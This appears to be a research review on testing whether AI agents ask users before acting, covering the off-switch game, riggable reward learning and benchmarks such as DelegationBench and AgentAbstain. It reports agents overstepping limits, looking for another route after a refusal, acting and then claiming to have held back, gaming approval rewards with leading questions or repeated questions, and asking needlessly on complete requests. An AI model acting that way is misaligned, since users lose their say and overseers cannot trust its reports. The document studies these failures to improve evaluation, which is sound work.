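Agents overstepped in 14.0% of runs where they consulted the user before finishing, compared with 21.6% of runs where they didn't. The odds of overstepping were still about 40% lower after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, the software around it, the reasoning effort and the subject area. The difference was in the same direction for every model and software framework. But they did not adjust for the individual task, and agents may ask more often on tasks where the limits are easy to notice.

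The simulated user is also much better at refusing than most people, and it never gets tired. Zhang and colleagues gave it a list of the forbidden actions and told it to split a bundled request into parts, agree to the permitted ones and refuse the rest. If its refusals account for the whole gap of 7.6 percentage points, the gap would shrink to about 4.5 points with users who refused 60% of such requests, as in Yan's study when people had to approve every action. It would shrink to about 1 point with users who refused 13.6%, like Anthropic's testers.

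This estimate is crude, because asking may also help in other ways, such as by prompting the user to restate what they want. Zhang and colleagues say that studies with real people are needed to conclude that asking causes agents to overstep less. The result supports giving agents a way to ask, but not rewarding them for every question.

### When deferring pays

A simple game-theory model helps explain why the quality of the user's answer matters so much. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues describe a robot that wants to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The action is worth U to the human, where U may be negative, and switching off is worth 0.

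Let π(U) be the probability that the human allows an action worth U. The robot's incentive to wait is

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0),

where E means the average over everything the robot considers possible. The first term is the expected result of letting the human decide, and the second is the best the robot can do alone.

For example, suppose an action has a 70% chance of being worth 10 and a 30% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 7 − 6 = 1 on average. The table shows what the robot gains by waiting for different kinds of human.

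| Human | Allows a good action | Allows a harmful action | Value of waiting | Gain over acting at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always decides correctly | 100% | 0% | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| Refuses as seldom as users and testers of Claude Code | 97% | 86.4% | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Allows everything | 100% | 100% | 1.0 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for the human's decision never does worse than the alternatives if the human always decides correctly, and does strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. Without that doubt, the robot gains nothing by waiting. If it knew that the action was worth 10, a perfect human would simply allow it, and with a human who refused 3% of good actions, the robot would lose 0.3 on average by waiting.

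They also derive a formula for the case where the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C).

Here π′(U) is how quickly the chance of approval rises as the action gets better, and Pr(C) is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. If the human's answer doesn't depend on U, the first term is zero and only the loss from arbitrary corrections remains. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

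A bonus for deferring removes this link between the human's judgement and the robot's decision to wait. With a bonus of b, the robot waits whenever Δ + b is positive. In the example, a bonus of 1 would make it wait even for the coin-tosser, or when it already knew the answer. The robot can therefore seek the user's approval when doing so has no value to the user.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the human is only partly rational, the robot must be uncertain to leave the switch alone. But making an agent unsure of everything isn't a good alternative to a bonus. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot with more doubt than the evidence justifies becomes less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) summarizes their result as requiring a fine balance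 between the robot's uncertainty and the human's irrationality.

The model also assumes that the robot can only announce what it wants to do, and that the human's answer depends only on how good the action is. But a language model that writes its own questions can choose the wording, the timing and what to leave out, all of which may change the answer.

### How an agent can choose its own instructions

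*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their goal while already pursuing it. It calls the learning process riggable if the agent's actions can change, on average, which goal it ends up with, and uninfluenceable if facts about the world fix the goal, so that asking can only reveal it.

In their example, a child decides on a career by asking a parent and accepting the answer. The child will earn a reward of 10 if told to become a banker and 1 if told to become a doctor, because banking is easier to succeed in. If the parents always agree, it doesn't matter which one the child asks, and the process is uninfluenceable. But if the mother will certainly say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can determine the career by choosing which parent to ask, and a child who wants the highest reward will ask the mother.

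The child would ask the mother even if doing so lost 1 point whichever career followed, because asking her would still give 10 − 1 = 9 points, while asking the father would give only 1. Yet for either career taken alone, asking the mother is the worse choice. Armstrong and colleagues prove that relabelling the possible goals is enough to make any riggable process wasteful in this way.

In an intermediate case, each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. The child can't expect a better career from asking one parent rather than the other, so the process is unriggable. But the choice of parent still affects the answer whenever the parents disagree.

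Armstrong and colleagues also trained simple agents in a small grid, where each step costs 0.1. A standard agent accepted whatever the first parent it asked said. A second agent treated the mother's answer as correct whether or not it asked her, and its goal served as the standard for judging both. The standard agent failed in several ways:

- When the mother was certain to say "banker", it walked over to ask her anyway, because only her spoken answer made banking its goal. It scored 9.5, while the other agent went straight to the money and scored 9.9.
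- When both parents were certain to say "doctor", it avoided asking. Its goal stayed half banker and half doctor, so it took the money and expected a score of 4.9. Its score on the correct goal was −0.1.
- When the parents' answers were independent, it asked the father because he was nearer. It expected 5.2 and really scored 2.45.

The same flaw produced a redundant question in one setting and silence in another. An agent can behave this way even without a bonus for asking, as long as its reward depends on the user's answer and it can influence that answer.

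The second agent illustrates the proposed remedy, which defines the goal by the answer a fixed way of asking would have produced. The agent can still talk to the father or try to influence the mother, but this no longer changes what counts as success.

### Why a leading question can earn more

The wording of a question can have the same effect as the choice of which parent to ask. Suppose an agent wants to delete a set of files, and there is a 30% chance the user still needs them. Deleting them saves the user 10 minutes if they are unneeded and wastes 60 if they are needed. In a neutral question, the agent lists the files, mentions that the user changed some of them this week, and offers to keep or delete them. In a leading question, it says it has found some clutter and asks whether it should finish the clean-up. The approval rates below are invented for illustration.

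| | Neutral question | Leading question |
|---|---|---|
| User approves if the files are unneeded | 95% | 99% |
| User approves if the files are needed | 20% | 85% |
| Overall approval rate | 72.5% | 94.8% |
| Average effect on the user | saves 3.1 minutes | costs 8.4 minutes |

If an approved deletion earns 1 point and a refused one earns nothing, the leading question scores 0.948 on average and the neutral one 0.725. A bonus for asking would apply to both and leave the difference unchanged. Training would favour the leading question, although the user would be better off if the agent did nothing. The process is also riggable in Armstrong and colleagues' sense, because the wording changes how likely deletion is to become the approved goal without changing the facts about the files.

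The incentive is easy to reverse if the scorer can check which files the user needed. Suppose the agent loses L points for deleting needed files, even when the user approved it. The neutral question then earns 0.665 − 0.06L and the leading one 0.693 − 0.255L, so the neutral question scores higher when L exceeds about 0.14. A score that excuses approved mistakes gives them the same credit as a success, which is equivalent to setting L to −1.

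### What a score should require

The same example shows what an approval has to achieve before it deserves credit. Let p be the chance that an action is harmful, H the harm it would do and G the benefit if it is harmless. Let r be the share of harmful requests the user refuses and f the share of harmless ones. Compared with acting at once, asking gains the user

p × H × r − (1 − p) × G × f,

minus the time it takes to answer. For the neutral question this is 0.3 × 60 × 0.8 − 0.7 × 10 × 0.05, or about 14 minutes, and for the leading question it is 2.6 minutes. All of the gain comes from the harmful requests that the user refuses.

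For r to be high, the user must have been able to say no. The agent has to ask before it acts, let the user refuse one part of a request without losing the rest, and respect the refusal. Whether the agent respects a refusal needs its own test because, as *Let the Agent Do It?* notes, agents are designed to look for another route after a user denies permission. A test builder can have the simulated user refuse and then check whether the agent reached the same result another way.

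The user must also have known what they were approving. The question should describe the action's effects, including any that can't be undone, and the approval should cover only what the question described. An automated judge can easily get this wrong. The check that Anthropic built to replace manual approval missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone too far. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but treated a loosely related instruction as consent. A user who asked Claude to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) had not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

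Finally, the agent's wording must not have produced the user's answer. One way to enforce this, suggested by Armstrong and colleagues' remedy, is to have a separate program write the question from a record of what the action would do, and to base the score on the answer to that question. The agent then gains nothing by adjusting its own wording. It could still influence the answer through when it asks or what it told the user earlier.

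In a constructed task, a test builder can check much of this at once by writing a harmless and a harmful version of the same action and comparing how often the user refuses each. Subtracting the refusal rate for the harmless version from the rate for the harmful one gives 0.75 for the neutral question and 0.14 for the leading one. The difference is zero for a user who approves everything, so the agent gets no credit for that user's approval.

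### Objections

Comparing refusal rates doesn't require neutral wording for its own sake, which matters because neutral wording could deprive people of good advice. A knowledgeable colleague would recommend an option, and a warning that a deletion is permanent also pushes the user towards an answer. If a warning raised refusals of harmful deletions from 80% to 95% and refusals of harmless ones from 5% to 10%, the difference would grow from 0.75 to 0.85, and the agent would score higher for including the warning.

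Many users prefer not to decide each step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for experienced users. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic suggests that they had moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in when needed. The figures don't prove that individual users changed, because people who disliked the product may have left before becoming experienced. Still, if the user can see and stop an easily reversible change, a score shouldn't penalize the agent for making it without asking.

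Automated checks may also protect people better than manual approval does. In Anthropic's test, the automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work. But when people refuse only 5% of dangerous commands, asking for their approval does little except record that they agreed. A check that removes routine prompts could mean that users get fewer, better questions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

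The hardest objection to answer is the amount of work involved. Checking one question with a simulated user might take 20 answers to the harmless version and 20 to the harmful one, while an ordinary score needs only one answer. Someone also has to write the harmful version and confirm that it is harmful. Because simulated users can approve actions that people would refuse, or refuse actions that tired people would approve, the result needs a check with real participants. With 100 harmful requests and a refusal rate of 80%, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points. Detecting fatigue also requires long sessions with only a few harmful requests in each.

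A developer could reduce the work by running the full comparison on only a sample of questions, focusing on actions that are hard or impossible to undo. During training, it takes less work to give no credit for user approval and score the outcome, penalizing harm even if the user approved it. Scoring outcomes works only when the developer knows what the user needed, and it can penalize an agent that asked a clear question and got a careless answer.

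## Testing whether a trained agent has learned judgement or the score

An agent can earn a high score for asking either by recognizing gaps or by merely learning the scoring rule, so a developer deciding whether to trust it needs further checks. It makes sense to start with the checks that need only written cases and finish with a trial involving people, because an agent that fails an early check may not be worth testing further.

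### Change one feature of the case

A matched pair is two cases that differ in one feature that should change the decision. DelegationBench, by Pochampally, has 48 such pairs among its 156 short scenarios. Each scenario gives an instruction, some context and one proposed action, and the model chooses whether to act, ask for permission, request a missing fact or refuse. The cases in a pair differ in whether the user asked for the action, how much is at stake, whether the action can be undone, or whether other people will see the result. In one pair, the user asks the model to clean up generated files. The proposed action moves a thumbnail to the Trash in one version and deletes it permanently in the other.

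Pochampally ran ten models five times on every scenario and compared their choices with those of three computer-science students. Agreement ranged from 50.6% to 73.4%. After seeing the benchmark, Pochampally also wrote a simple keyword rule. The rule requests information if the text contains one of 15 phrases that might signal a missing fact, asks for permission if one of 14 risk words appears outside the instruction, and otherwise acts. It agreed with the students on 69.1% of scenarios, a higher rate than eight of the ten models, but its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs.

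Agreement with the students was a weak standard partly because they often disagreed with each other. All three chose the same response on 79 scenarios, two of the three agreed on 70, and all three differed on seven. Claude Sonnet 5 agreed with one student 53% of the time and with another 78%. The best model's 73.4% agreement was about as high as one student's agreement with the other two, so a higher score might only mean a closer match to these three students.

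The models moved in the intended direction in 22 to 34 of the 48 pairs, but some of those moves could also be chance. A model that chose at random whether to act in all five trials of each version would act less often on the second version in 38% of pairs, or about 18 of the 48, which is twice as many as the keyword rule. It would also move the wrong way in about 18 pairs, so a tester should subtract the wrong-way pairs from the right-way pairs. Qwen 3.6, the least consistent of the ten models, moved the right way in 34 pairs and the wrong way in two, which can't be noise.

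More movement isn't always better either. The share of students who chose to act moved in the intended direction in only 20 pairs. When the user had asked only for a review of the calendar, every model became much less willing to edit it, but the students still often accepted the edits. In 13 of the 24 pairs on stakes and reversibility, something besides the intended feature also changed.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of these problems by specifying the right decision for both halves of each pair. Each of its 263 pairs contains a task the agent should complete and a version with one change that should make the agent refuse or ask. An agent gets credit only if it handles both correctly, so always acting or always refusing scores zero, as under VEHBench's rule, and deciding at random can't average more than 25%. The best of 17 models scored 59.5%.

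Even this score can hide different faults. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 scored almost the same, but Gemini completed 90.5% of the tasks it should have completed and held back on 65.4% of those it should not have completed, while Claude completed 76.5% and held back on 79.0%. The test accepts a refusal even where a question would have been more useful, so it measures whether a model stops when it should, not how good its questions are.

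To test clarification questions, evaluators can give the agent both a complete task and a version with one fact removed. An agent that asks for clarification on both is asking out of habit.

### Change the wording

An agent may have learned to be careful only when a prompt resembles the ones used in training. Pochampally presented 48 scenarios in five formats: the original menu of responses, the same menu in varying order, a shorter version, one phrased like a policy, and an open question. The formats were meant to be equivalent in content, but how often a model acted still depended on the format. The rate varied least for Claude Opus 4.8, by up to 4.2 percentage points, and most for GPT-OSS-20B, by up to 52.5.

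The policy-like version caused the largest shift in eight of the ten models, so its wording may have changed the meaning slightly. Still, a benchmark can't report a single rate of asking for a model that acts twice as often under one wording as under another. Varying the order of the options is an easy improvement, and it gave the closest match to the students' votes for nine of the models.

### Make the agent do the task

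A model that makes good decisions about a proposed action may not do so when it carries out a task itself. Pochampally turned 48 scenarios into tasks with 15 simulated tools. The model had to choose its own actions instead of judging a proposed one, but it could ask the user at any point. For five of the ten models, the table gives the percentage of runs in which the model asked for permission when judging, and the percentage in which it ended by asking the user when acting.

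| Model | Judging | Acting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.2 | 15.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23.3 | 16.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32.5 | 20.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.0 | 6.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 47.5 | 4.2 |

All ten models asked less when acting. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had agreed with the students more than any other model, so a benchmark based on judgements would have ranked it first. When it had to do the work, however, it asked in only about one run in 24.

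Little of the drop in asking seems to come from agents choosing safer actions that need no approval, which would be a good reason to ask less. The models hardly ever used a different tool from the one originally proposed, and two reviewers judged that at least 94% of a sample of calls to that tool did what the scenario had proposed. But the two settings also differed in response format and in whether the prompt mentioned permission, so the experiment doesn't identify the cause.

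*SEAM* (2026) tests computer-use agents on matched harmful and harmless tasks. Given the facts and time to reason, models said to stop on 90–97% of the harmful tasks and 9–15% of the harmless ones. At the moment of confirming an action, agents said to stop on 29–45% of harmful tasks if the decisive fact was on the page in front of them, but on only 2–14% if they had read it several screens earlier. Agents apparently neglect earlier information when they decide whether to act, so a tester should place the decisive fact early in a long task.

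Forgetting can't be the whole explanation, since models in *Says Block, Still Acts* (2026) sometimes judged that an action should be blocked and still preferred to take it. In the AgentAbstain tasks where the reason to stop emerged during the work, 74% of the failures came after the agent had seen that reason in a tool's output. Liu and colleagues found 115 runs in which the agent took the action and then told the user it had held back, so a tester should check the record of actions as well as the final message.

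The test should continue after an agent asks a question. Pochampally answered 227 questions with "Yes, go ahead with that action." The agent nearly always went ahead after a simple permission question, but after only 75% of questions that mixed permission with a request for information, 65% of those that offered alternatives and 33% of those about timing. The agents that didn't go ahead weren't ignoring the user. They couldn't tell from "yes" which alternative or time the user wanted, so a test that always replies "yes" would misjudge them. A test should also include refusals. In a separate study with written policies, no model took the action the user had denied in any of 268 runs.

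Three of the models also followed written policies almost perfectly. One such policy allowed rescheduling a meeting only if every attendee was an employee. The models' accuracy, averaged over cases for acting and cases for asking, was between 97.3% and 100%, so the low rates of asking don't come from a general inability to follow rules. A developer who knows which actions need approval should probably write them down rather than rely on training to teach the agent to infer them, though the agent will still need judgement in cases no one thought to write a rule for.

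### Change the user's answer

The changed-answer test shows whether a question affects what the agent does. The tester stops a run just after a question, continues it once with each of two different answers, and compares the results. If an agent asks which separator to use in a file, the tester can answer "semicolon" in one continuation and "tab" in the other. If the agent uses commas in both, the question was perfunctory. The changed-answer test compares finished work, whereas Li, Wu and Meng removed the reply and measured how the probability of the right answer changed.

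Task success is a poor test of an agent's judgement, because an agent can succeed by guessing. *EgoUseBench* (2026) reviewed successful runs on tasks where the user's request could refer to more than one item. In 55 of 64 successes for three of the models, nothing had settled which item the user meant, and the agent guessed correctly. The agent had received an answer that settled it in only three of the 64.

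Learning to ask doesn't ensure that a model benefits from the answer. Su and Healey (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Enough*, trained two small models on sample conversations about financial documents. Before training, the models almost never asked about ambiguous queries. Training raised the rate to 68% and 71%, but when the models asked, their final answers were right only 28% and 18% of the time. Su and Healey conclude that using the reply is the main difficulty. Some failures must have another cause, because the simulated user replied "irrelevant" to questions that missed the point. The changed-answer test separates the two problems if the tester includes only questions that received a real answer.

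The tester should judge whether the agent followed the answer it received, even if the answer was wrong. In PersonaCUABench, 9% of the simulated users' answers conflicted with the task. Li and colleagues describe a case in which agents asked which year the user meant and were told 2025 or 2026, although the website had data only for 2024. All of those runs failed, but the run on the original request, where the agent asked nothing, passed. A score based only on the expected result would have rewarded agents for ignoring the user.

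One of the alternative answers should be "I don't know", because an agent could follow both "semicolon" and "tab" and still invent a separator when the user can't name one. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) found that agents may carry on when the decisive evidence is missing, and that they react more to a user's conflicting claim than to a lack of evidence.

Agents vary from run to run, so the tester should also continue some runs twice with the same answer. If those results differ as often as the ones with different answers, the answer had no measurable effect. Comparing runs with and without the exchange shows whether asking helped at all. *CLEAT* (2026) uses such paired continuations to estimate how much a clarification adds to success. None of these comparisons detects redundant questions, since an agent could ask for a fact it already had and then follow whatever the user said.

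### Count repeats and replace the user

A tester can count repeated questions without new runs by going through the existing records and marking every question whose answer the agent had already received, even if the agent rephrased the question. This count matters most if the printed Ask-F1 formula was used as the reward, because it gives credit for repeats.

*One Policy Is Enough* (2026) trained a model to use chemistry tools and rewarded it only for making the needed calls. The model made 18.3 calls per problem when about three were needed, and half of its calls were repeats. In 97% of cases, it ran out of calls without answering. Adding precision to the reward brought the number down to about three calls per problem. An agent rewarded only for asking the needed questions has the same incentive to ask too many, though it may behave differently with users.

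Replacing the simulated user detects an agent that has learned what one model responds to, as in the run where Zeng and colleagues saw performance collapse with a different customer. For HiL-Bench, the tester could use another language model as the judge, with newly written sample questions. A stricter judge would lower every agent's score, so the tester would need to check whether the trained agent's score drops more than the untrained one's. Suh and colleagues took a similar precaution by using two models to judge conversations during training and three different ones to judge the finished assistants.

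The new user should also behave differently. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested their method with an inattentive user who had a 20% chance of brushing off each question with a reply such as "Just go with your best guess." They later raised this to as high as 90%. An agent that has learned to keep asking until it gets an answer would annoy this user, and one that relies on complete answers would fail.

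### Use an outside measure, then people

The next check is a measure that played no part in training, such as the pass rate that Trinh and colleagues reported for their trained model. It can reveal when an agent's score for asking is rising even though the agent asks empty questions or doesn't use the answers. The measure remains independent only as long as no one uses it to choose between versions of the agent.

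A trial with people comes last because it costs the most, but its results can overturn those of the other tests. Seshadri and colleagues found that success with simulated users does not reliably predict success with real ones. The trial should include both complete and incomplete requests. It should also compare the trained agent with the version before training, because a good result may otherwise reflect abilities the agent already had.

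### A worked audit

This example is invented. A developer trains agent A with the printed Ask-F1 formula as its reward. Agent B starts from the same model but is trained differently. The test has 100 tasks with two missing facts each, plus the complete version of each task. In the trial with people, each agent completes 200 sessions, half of them with complete requests.

| Measure | A before training | A after training | B |
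|---|---|---|---|
| Ask-F1 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Precision | 50% | 70% | 63% |
| Recall | 25% | 55% | 60% |
| Questions on the 100 incomplete tasks | 100 | 300 | 190 |
| Repeated questions | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Ask-F1 with each missing fact counted once | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| Ask-F1 with a different simulated user | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| False-ask rate | 10% | 85% | 12% |
| Asks on the incomplete version only | 38% | 14% | 80% |
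| Follows a changed answer | 78% | 34% | 86% |
| Success with people | 45% | 44% | 58% |

Training nearly doubled agent A's Ask-F1. A has the same score as the other trained agent and higher measured precision, but a third of its questions repeat ones the user has already answered. If each fact is counted only once, 110 of A's 300 questions are useful, and its Ask-F1 is 220/500 = 0.44. A also scores lower with a different simulated user, which suggests that some of its wording works mainly on the judge used in training.

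A also asks questions on 85 of the 100 complete requests, and it distinguishes the two versions of a task less often than it did before training. It now finds 110 missing facts instead of 50, but this helps users little because A usually does the same thing whatever they reply.

Agent B gets its score without repeating questions and keeps most of it with the new user. It usually doesn't ask questions when a request is complete, and the answers it gets affect its work. Its success with people is 13 points higher than before training, with a margin of error of about 10 points, so the gain is probably real but could be small. B passes the audit in that its Ask-F1 reflects useful questions, but it still misses 40% of the facts, which a developer might reasonably decide is too many.

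The developer could repair agent A by counting each fact once in the reward, adding complete tasks to the training set, and rewarding the finished work.

### When the checks become targets

A developer who repairs the reward in this way is training the agent to pass some of the checks. An agent penalized for asking questions about complete requests may learn to recognize those requests by their length. If it is rewarded for changing its work when the user's answer changes, it may copy the user's words into the work without considering whether they fit.

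An agent could also game matched pairs. In DelegationBench, the 12 pairs for each feature come from only three families of scenarios, and the scenarios are public. An agent trained on them could learn that "permanently" means it should ask. Another part of the benchmark guards against this by varying alarming words and real consequences separately. It uses both "permanently delete" and "remove" for a disposable cache file and for a thesis. Pochampally found that the consequences changed the rate of acting at least as much as the words did, on average across the models.

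Hidden test sets keep an agent from memorizing the cases. HiL-Bench has 200 public tasks and 100 private ones, but Trinh and colleagues built both groups in the same way. An agent that has learned to assume something is always missing would do equally well on the private tasks. A hidden set needs to differ from the public one in whatever an agent might exploit, such as the share of complete requests, the length of the tasks or the model playing the user.

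Hidden tasks also become less reliable as a test when a developer reuses them to choose between versions of an agent. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions on 100 hidden tasks, and each version has a true success rate of 60%. The best one will score about 69% by luck. If the developer keeps that version and starts another round, they gradually fit the agent to the hidden tasks, even though no one has seen them. One remedy is to hold back a second set of tasks and use it only once, on the version the developer intends to release.

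New tasks can replace those that no longer work as tests. Liu and colleagues built a system that generates new task pairs and the simulated software they run on. Three people each rated 94% to 98% of a sample as well designed, so a few tasks in every hundred may be faulty. An agent trained on many such tasks could also learn patterns specific to the generator, which is a reason to use more than one. Because new tasks may be easier or harder, the tester should run an older, unchanged agent on both the old and new tasks before concluding that a newer agent has improved.

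The tester can also check whether the measures detect deliberate faults. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave simulated users ten such faults, such as pursuing the wrong goal or approving broken work. Three existing sets of measures detected six, five and six of them, and the combined scores even favoured the users who approved broken work. The researchers' own measures detected all ten, but they designed these measures in response to the gaps they had found, so the measures might still miss other faults.

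A developer can apply the same method to agents by building one that asks a stock question on every task, one that repeats questions the user has answered, and one that ignores every reply, and then putting all three through the audit. If any passes, the audit needs another check before anyone relies on it.
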